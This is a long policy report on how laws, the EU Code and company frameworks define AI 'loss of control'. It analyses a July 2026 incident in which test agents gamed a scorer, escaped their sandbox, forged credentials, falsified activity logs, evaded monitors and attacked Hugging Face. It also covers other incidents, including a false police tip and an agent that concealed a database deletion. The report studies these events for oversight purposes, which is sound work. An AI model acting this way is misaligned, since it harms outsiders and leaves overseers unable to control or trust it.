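OpenAI wrote one framework for both SB 53 and the Code, and its definition of loss of control combines language from the two. The inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model comes from the Code. The rest comes from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model evading control or autonomously doing what would be a serious crime if a human did it. OpenAI lists misalignment, deception and self-improvement as possible sources of the risk, but omits several that the Code lists, including self-replication and power-seeking.

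OpenAI then sets three tiers. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow situations and after heavy prompting. A Tier 2 model does long, complex tasks about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, even when someone monitors the reasoning it writes out before answering (its chain of thought). A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and hides so well that monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading human control.

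The upper tiers combine skill at ordinary work with skill at concealment, and the framework doesn't specify where to place a model that has only one of them. A model that was mediocre at programming but excellent at hiding from its monitors would not clearly reach Tier 2, though it might be harder to control than a brilliant programmer that hid nothing. OpenAI calls the tiers "exploratory", except those for self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. It uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a tier, although it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out.

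Other companies may not use the phrase at all. METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025, and their closest categories to loss of control varied widely:

| Closest category in the framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Naver, xAI |
| Misalignment | Google DeepMind |
| Autonomy or autonomous replication | Magic, Microsoft |
| Automated AI research or self-improvement only | Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI |
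| None of these | Cohere, G42, Meta, NVIDIA |

Some companies have since replaced these documents, and OpenAI's entry predates its new framework. Under SB 53, a large developer in the last row must still address the subject, because its framework has to cover the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight, but it could do so in a single vague paragraph.

The frameworks also measure danger differently. Microsoft uses descriptions of capability, which it defends as more flexible while the science is still developing, whereas xAI uses a numerical threshold. In August 2025 xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI said the threshold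 did not apply to a model designed for coding. The newsletter objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for a model that acts on computers as an agent. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI faced no penalty under it. The episode suggests that a precise threshold does little to constrain a company that can decide afterwards which models it covers.

### Two complaints against OpenAI

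The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by departing from its own commitments. The February 2026 complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a newly released coding model and the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its internal scheme for classifying models. The framework requires safeguards for such models against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden capabilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

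OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the text, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report for the new model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the original documents did not look ambiguous to him.

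OpenAI also maintained that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but it has no definitive test for this and relies on indirect ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI wrote the condition, interpreted it, and chose the evidence used to show that the model did not meet it.

Ambiguity would give OpenAI only a limited defence in court. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about compliance if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The act has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, so OpenAI would have to persuade the court that its reading was correct. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

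In May, OpenAI designated the new Frontier Governance Framework as its framework for SB 53. It still uses the Preparedness Framework, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could now argue that the act no longer penalises it for failing to follow the Preparedness Framework. If that argument succeeded, the penalty would not cover some of OpenAI's most demanding promises. The attorney general could reply that OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices. Misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk would be unlawful in either case.

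The Midas Project's September complaint relied on the new framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the new framework explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements.

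The Frontier Governance Framework contains language that supports each side. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", which might excuse a missing tier. But it also states that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. When a large developer releases a new model, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework, with the results. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary if it assessed Astra for loss of control, and it appears to have departed from its framework if it made no such assessment.

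OpenAI's best answer is probably that it published the relevant evidence under another name. Its *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, including getting around controls. That comparison is useful, but a model can improve on its predecessor and still be dangerous, whereas a tier would place Astra on a fixed scale.

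Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but apparently not over either complaint. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mention neither the Midas Project nor SB 53.

### Who else could settle the meaning

Bonta's suit alleges a public nuisance and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, so a company's wording can count against it even without SB 53. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the disputed practices, which could cost it far more than $1 million. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80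 times during testing, and a judge may have to consider what "losing control" means in ordinary use. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and no court has tested the allegations.

SB 53's wording might also come before a court in a whistleblower case. The act protects employees who report a suspected violation and lets them sue over retaliation. A judge would have to decide whether the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the act. That might involve interpreting the company's framework, but it wouldn't necessarily require a ruling on whether a violation had occurred.

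California's Department of Technology must review each year the definitions in SB 53 that determine who has to comply, and must finish the first review by 1 January 2027. The review doesn't cover the definition of "loss of control". The department must consider international standards, the views of industry and academics, and whether outsiders could verify that a definition applies. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to adopt, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. An earlier draft of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, but the legislature removed that power.

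The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no express power to define the terms in them. It could still introduce a definition indirectly, by letting developers follow a federal reporting rule instead. If the federal rule defined loss of control, developers that chose this route would use its definition.

The EU's AI Office has more influence because the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The office could tell a signatory that "exploratory" tiers are not measurable enough, and other signatories would probably revise theirs. If a company challenged the office's decision, the EU's courts would make the final ruling.

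### Expertise and self-interest

The main argument for letting companies write the definitions is that they know more about their models than legislators do. In a Carnegie study, Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while the state verifies their claims. They warn that governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work. Companies can also move faster. If OpenAI discovered a new way for models to hide their reasoning, it could rewrite its tiers in a few weeks, while a legislature might need a year or more. The argument is reasonable, but readers should know that some of the people behind the study have since moved to organisations with a stake in the question. One writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

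Companies' expertise is a better reason to let them design tests than to let them decide what the public should tolerate. How often a model evades its monitor is a technical question, but whether one evasion in a hundred is acceptable depends on who would bear the consequences. OpenAI accepts much of this. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* says such decisions should be made by representative government, "not by private companies acting alone". OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

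SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of omitting its tiers only because OpenAI had written tiers into its framework. If a company's framework said only that it "considers" loss of control, it would be almost impossible to show that the company had breached it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, describes the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported in 2026 that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, had warned that many of these companies were quietly weakening their commitments.

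The frameworks were already thin before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. These results suggest that courts will often find little in a framework to enforce, though they don't prove bad faith, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods.

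Differences in how companies define and test for loss of control are useful while nobody knows which tests work, since a good method at one company can spread to others. But they make it harder for officials to compare two models and for the public to know whether either is safe. A regulator could reduce this problem by defining loss of control itself, letting companies propose the tests, and rejecting weak ones. The EU's arrangement is closest to this. However, a mistake in the common definition would affect every company at once and take longer to correct.

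## Did the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 count as loss of control?

The Hugging Face breach was not a loss of control as the International AI Safety Reports define it, but it probably was under the EU's Code of Practice. A California official said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Evidence that came out about two weeks later makes that conclusion more doubtful but does not clearly show it was wrong.

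### What happened

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could attack software. It had turned off the filters that block high-risk hacking in its public products, and it ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to have no internet access. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal service that supplied software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them examine its records.

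The attack grew out of attempts to cheat on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data, but the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into through that flaw. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the task. They expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained this way, so they looked for ways to fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack, 97 hoped to learn about the scorer or gain access to it. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

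Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion itself, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test runs that day. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out its agents were responsible when staff then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials they had found and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

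OpenAI missed several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. In early July the agents overloaded the package service until it failed, and responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator access to it. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day. OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' written reasoning but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before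 the breach.

About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

### The harm triggers in SB 53

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for the Institute for Law and AI in July, applied the state laws to the breach. Arnold and Llerena concluded that three of the four triggers did not apply because the harm those triggers require had not occurred.

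California's model-weights and loss-of-control triggers both require a death or injury, and the breach injured nobody. For eleven days, from 8 to 19 July, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. But without an injury, California officials never had to decide whether this was a loss of control, or whether losing control of 700 agents means losing control of the model they run on.

The catastrophe trigger comes closer to being met. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and arguably evaded their developer's control, and the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct. But the damage was far below $1 billion. On the looser reading of the act, smaller losses count if the event could have caused damage on that scale, so Hugging Face's repair costs might be enough. Someone would still have to show that the attack could have done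 that much damage, when the agents were mostly after information about a test.

### Deception, as it looked in July

A developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done this, because the agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information after getting around its restrictions. But the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task, and public reports at the time did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

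The act makes an exception for deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena thought the exception probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. KQED, however, reported that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better, since the exception covers only tests meant to provoke deception.

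Arnold and Llerena expected the last requirement, that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", to be the hardest to meet. An agent that can hack on its own is more dangerous than one that cannot, but most improvements in AI also add to the danger. The breach caused limited financial damage and no injuries, far less harm than the disasters the act describes. They concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

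### The state's answer

Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The agency later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

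That explanation is correct, but it describes the breach as a cybersecurity incident and does not address whether the agents deceived OpenAI. It would apply just as well to a human criminal who broke into an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### What the August reports add

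OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on 26 August, sixteen days after Snow spoke. The reports supplied much of the information Arnold and Llerena had lacked, because Wijk and colleagues could examine the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

The investigators found that agents had developed a way to falsify their own activity records, so that an agent appeared to run one command while running another. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained such false entries, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their records. Some tried to delete or edit earlier entries, but the investigators found no case where this worked. Agents also often reasoned about evading automated security checks, including OpenAI's.

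OpenAI could reply that the agents were not deceiving their developer. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' stated reason for falsifying records was always to fool the automated scorer. They found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people, and the clearest examples were aimed at outsiders such as Hugging Face. In one, an agent submitted malicious code with a description that made it look like a temporary diagnostic. A scorer marks a test, so it is arguably neither a control nor a form of monitoring. The check the agents were trying to fool also did not exist in OpenAI's version.

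An agent that falsifies its activity record to fool a scorer also misleads OpenAI's staff, who would read the record to find out what the agent had done. The act refers to deception "to subvert" controls or monitoring, and a court would have to decide whether this means the agent's purpose or the effect of what it did.

OpenAI's reports contain stronger evidence on this point. In June an agent presented a forged credential to the package service, and agents used it to gain administrator access. On 13 July agents forged administrator credentials for the same service. Access rules are a control, and the agents used false credentials to get round them. The act does not define "deceptive techniques", but forgery is deceptive in the usual sense of the word. A lawyer for OpenAI might still call this ordinary hacking and argue that, if a forged credential is enough, many computer intrusions would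 involve deception.

The August evidence also supports Arnold and Llerena's view of the exception for evaluations. The test instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw and included a warning that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke cheating or the falsification of records.

The reports don't settle how far the breach increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, also calls it a major warning shot. But OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise computer systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. The research model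 was never meant for release, and OpenAI has since locked it away. However, SB 53 covers risks from developing and using a model as well as from releasing it, so a safer public product would not be enough to rule out catastrophic risk under that law.

The wording of the trigger makes the case for reporting harder, because the deception itself must demonstrate the increased risk. Small, obvious tests of false records do not show that a disaster has become much more likely. The forged credentials are stronger evidence, because they gave the agents lasting control of a service that OpenAI relied on to keep them off the internet. A court would probably find an increased risk if it considered the whole episode, but might not if it considered only the deceptive steps.

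On this evidence, the breach probably involved deception of the developer, and the exception for evaluations probably does not apply. The official conclusion therefore depends on whether the breach increased catastrophic risk, which the agency did not mention in its published explanation.

The evidence has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read most of the records. They found that it often took the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded events after 13 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters, which might have given them new ways to alter records.

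If the breach was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report was due on 4 August. The deadline was arguably earlier, because responders had found the administrator-level compromise of the package service on 5 July. Under New York's 72-hour rule, which was not yet in force, a report on that compromise could have been due on 8 July, three days before agents began breaking into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could have answered that the leaders handling the response did not yet know about the message board, and so had no reason to believe that catastrophic risk had increased. That answer would be weaker if the company were treated as knowing what the staff who investigated the June alert knew.

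### The International AI Safety Reports

The 2025 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as requiring that AI be outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. OpenAI always had a clear path because it could end the test runs, though it did not know until 19 July that it needed to. It arguably also kept the ability to oversee its agents, since it had working monitors, though it had not applied them to these tests.

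Under the 2026 edition, the answer depends on whether regaining control was "extremely costly". Ending the runs, revoking credentials and locking away the research model probably was not. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to safety work, and it described the delays to its research as significant. Counting these measures as part of regaining control would bring the breach closer to the definition, but they were mainly precautions against another incident.

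The breach does meet the lower threshold of the UN's scientific panel on AI, because OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for days.

### The EU's rules

Under the Code of Practice, a developer that can no longer reliably direct a model has lost control of it, even if the developer can still modify the model and shut it down. OpenAI was in roughly that position. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and almost all of them carried on. Of 533 agents active on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. A few read the messages and left, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical".

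The agents on the message board were a minority of the tens of thousands launched, but that would be a weak defence for OpenAI because they broke into another company. Reliability has to depend partly on what happens when a system fails, and a few hundred failing agents are too many if each can take part in a cyberattack.

OpenAI has signed the Code, so it should treat the breach as evidence in its later assessments of loss of control. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the breach as a serious incident. The breach caused no deaths or injuries, and neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators described any serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The stolen credentials and copied data could amount to serious harm to property, but it is unclear whether data counts as property under the AI Act.

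OpenAI's initial report was due by 25 July if the Code's five-day deadline for cyberattacks applies even when none of the Act's listed harms has occurred. If the Act's definition applies instead, OpenAI probably had nothing to report. The Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August.

The Act excludes research and testing done before a model reaches the market. This could exclude most of the incident, since about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased prototype. The exclusion would be much harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on Sol reproduced one of the attacks and copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If Sol was on sale in the EU, its developer's duties under the Act applied to it, even though it played a much smaller part in the attack.

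Article 14 did not apply, because its requirements do not take effect until December 2027 and a hacking test of a general-purpose model is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. If OpenAI had been under a similar duty, it would have met it only in part. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect unusual behaviour and stop a system. OpenAI's staff could do both in June. They traced the alert to agents using the package service as a message board and a route through the network, but advised letting the test continue. The leaders who handled the failure in early July did not know about the message board, so they were poorly placed to interpret what they saw.

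| Text | Did the breach meet the test? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: weights, catastrophe and loss-of-control triggers | No | No deaths or injuries, and damage far below $1 billion |
| SB 53: deception trigger | Disputed; a state official said no | Whether the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk |
| International AI Safety Report 2025 | No | OpenAI could end the test runs |
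| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Probably not | Ending them was not extremely costly |
| EU Code: loss of control | Probably | OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Probably not | No clear case of a listed harm, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model |
| EU AI Act: Article 14 | Not applicable | Not yet in force, and not a high-risk use |

### Three smaller cases

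Other incidents in 2026 caused less harm or involved fewer agents.

Merken and Scarcella report that Anthropic's Claude models hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured, that the breaches went back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. The agents may not have had to bypass any control if Anthropic had accidentally left them a route to the internet. An agent that attacked a real company believing it was part of the exercise would have been following its instructions, so the incident would show a failure to set up the test more than a failure to direct the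 model.

In the second case, which involved no hacking, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised. A person at Anthropic could presumably have stopped the model at any time, so neither International AI Safety Report would count this as a loss of control. The Code's definition might, because the model repeatedly acted where nobody had told it to.

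In the third case, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. The tip misled the police, not Anthropic, so it does not fit SB 53's deception trigger. If officers had acted on it and injured someone, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control, and a court would then have had to decide what the phrase means.

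| Incident | Reportable under SB 53? | International AI Safety Reports | EU Code: loss of control | Serious incident under the EU Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's breaches of three companies | No | No | Unclear, depending on what the agents took their task to be | Possibly, if the package did serious damage |
| Visa applications on a live site | No | No | Possibly | No |
| False police tip | No | No | Possibly | Probably not, unless it led to serious harm |

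All three cases fall below SB 53's threshold, mostly for the same reason as the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar escapes disclosed by Meta did not trigger the act either. A May incident that Reuters linked to OpenAI, in which agents hijacked a German website, also did not trigger it, according to Mission Local. Hoefer thinks voluntary federal guidance from October 2026 would probably cover the visa applications, because it includes agents that break their operator's controls even if nobody outside the company is affected.

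### The inquiries

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the breach, and in November he sued OpenAI without relying on SB 53, as far as press reports show. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI but had little success by September, according to Mission Local. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

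The outside investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security failure had spread or how well the company had investigated it. An official inquiry could cover these subjects. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that what OpenAI had known and when remained an open question.

The answer could also matter in a criminal case. Merken and Scarcella explain that if an autonomous AI system commits a crime, federal prosecutors could argue that the company behind it recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. In this case, prosecutors would need to establish what OpenAI's staff understood about the May and June warnings when the tests resumed on 7 July.

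## How have researchers divided loss of control into degrees?

During the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could stop its agents but could not keep them to their task, so it had one kind of control and lacked another. Several groups of researchers have proposed ways to grade such cases by the damage, the warning signs, the difficulty of recovery, or what people can still achieve. These methods can grade the same event very differently, and an official could check only a few of the boundaries between grades within days of an incident.

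### The case for degrees

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control in *Signals in the Noise*. They point out that a chatbot that gets around one of its safety rules is technically a loss of control, and so is a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown while gathering resources around the world. These events need very different responses, so an official who hears only that there has been a "loss of control" learns little.

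Researchers describe loss of control as varying in severity and in speed. People can lose control of AI in an afternoon or over decades, as in gradual disempowerment.

Bollinger and colleagues also treat loss of control as a property of the whole setting in which a model works, not just of the model. Their research, which included 14 expert interviews, suggested that as agents prove useful, operators stop reading the agents' outputs critically and lose track of what the agents have done. The same model could therefore be under control in one office but not in another.

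This is a good argument that control varies, but it doesn't show where to divide the range. Control could vary smoothly from complete to none, and any boundary would then be chosen for convenience.

### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research found no common definition of loss of control, so they looked at the scenarios people have in mind when they discuss it. They reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies, and kept passages that explained in detail how an AI system might cause some outcome. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four definitions, which came from the EU Code, the 2025 International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

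Only 12 of the 40 scenarios were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate their cost. Four of these ended in human extinction. The other eight involved pandemics, damage to critical infrastructure, war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

Stix and colleagues rated each scenario on severity, meaning how many people it affected and how badly, and on persistence, meaning how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. Interrupting the harm is like stopping a row of dominoes halfway, without having to stand the fallen ones up again. They used economic cost to measure both, because disasters that are worse or last longer tend to cost more. This gave them three degrees:

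| Degree | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that is easy to contain, costing less than about $1.4 billion | A coding agent deletes a company's database after being told to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | An AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before engineers take the systems offline |
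| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, which is permanent | Human extinction |

Stix and colleagues took the boundary between deviation and bounded loss from a 2011 US government risk assessment, adjusting it for inflation. The assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Its threshold was $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI system did $500 million of damage to a power station, this could therefore count as a national-level event under the US assessment but only as a deviation under Apollo Research's classification.

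The upper boundary is "existential catastrophe", meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Stix and colleagues found no accepted figure for this, so the line on their graph is only illustrative.

Using one cost estimate for both severity and persistence weakens the scheme, because it cannot distinguish an expensive event that ends within an hour from a cheap one that never ends. A harmless program that nobody could delete would score close to zero for persistence. The researchers accept that the two measures are not always equivalent, but consider them close enough for the scenarios they plotted.

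The 12 scenarios also give little support to the $1.4 billion boundary. The cheapest would cost about $30 billion, so any boundary between the two amounts would sort the scenarios the same way. Stix and colleagues present their boundaries as aids to intuition and do not claim they are exact.

Stix and colleagues go further and conclude that "loss of control" does not cover the AI failures of 2025, because no concrete scenario in the literature was so small. But they had selected works about the implications of future AI progress, which were always likely to describe disasters. Their argument about the EU Code is better, because one deleted database does not have the significant impact on the EU market that a systemic risk requires. Even so, a small failure can be evidence of a large risk, and they accept that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine".

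### Warning levels

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, grade the signs that loss of control may be approaching. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and adapted a method that intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. In their terms, an indicator is a type of behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an indication is a documented case of it. They list seven indicators:

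- scheming, or covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to follow the right ones
- manipulation, which includes finding and exploiting vulnerable users
- deception, or systematically giving people false beliefs
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without authorisation, such as network access or extra permissions
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that only looked right in training, like the AI that learned to go to the coin's usual place
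- drift, in which a system gradually becomes less reliable or less safe after release

The scale then runs from Level 0 to Level 5. "Live use" here means use in real products and services, as opposed to tests.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or live use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in live use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
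| 3, high | Several live incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in the same system, or behaviour that is becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread live incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
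| 5, emergency | Control and containment have fundamentally failed, corrections do not work and there is harm on a large scale, or a system has pursued the wrong goals on its own with cascading effects |

Like the UK's terrorism threat level, the scale describes the general state of danger more than any one event. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but their evidence seems to put it at Level 2 or above, because some of the incidents they describe happened in live use.

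One of these is the database deletion that Stix and colleagues classify as a deviation. The agent created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion, then falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The incident matches parts of their Level 4 description, which includes concealment, measurable harm and three indicators in one case. But they also call the incident isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. They don't explain whether an event has to meet every criterion in a level's description or only one.

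The level also depends on how many incidents people notice. Bollinger and colleagues report that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026 in more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of AI conversations. The monthly count was 4.9 times higher at the end of that period than at the start. This increase could justify moving from Level 2 to Level 3, but part of it may come from more people using agents and posting the results.

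### Recovery that is costly or impossible

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* covers only the catastrophic end of the range, which it divides by whether recovery is "extremely costly" or "impossible." In the first case, governments need plans to contain the system, remove the threat and rebuild, while in the second, only work done beforehand can help.

That preparation can move an event from one side of the boundary to the other, so an event's classification depends on the world's defences as well as on the AI system. Suppose a hostile AI system took over the software that runs a country's power stations. If engineers could shut the stations down only through that software, recovery might be impossible. If they also had physical switches that only people could operate, recovery might be possible but extremely costly.

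The paper splits the extremely costly cases into adversarial and accidental ones. In an adversarial case, a system deliberately works against human control, so responders should take increasingly severe measures and keep each in place until they verify that the threat is gone. Accidental cases include heavy dependence on AI and groups of systems that interact too fast for people to intervene. For these, the paper recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply.

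It also sorts incidents into three classes by the response they justify:

- Class 0 needs only targeted measures, up to disrupting a single data centre.
- Class 1 justifies significant restrictions on infrastructure, such as cutting off parts of a network.
- Class 2 justifies widespread emergency shutdowns, including of electricity, which could harm billions of people.

Class 0 fits the paper's own definition poorly. It includes events that a developer could easily stop without outside help, and it is hard to see how regaining control would then be extremely costly. Although the scheme is meant only for catastrophes, the paper also names a lesser category, "sub-LOC," for partial failures after which people still have a straightforward way to regain full control.

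### Control as setting and getting goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that most writers on loss of control never explain what control is. Under their definition, a goal must not be certain to happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen. Winning the lottery by luck does not count either, because nobody can do it reliably.

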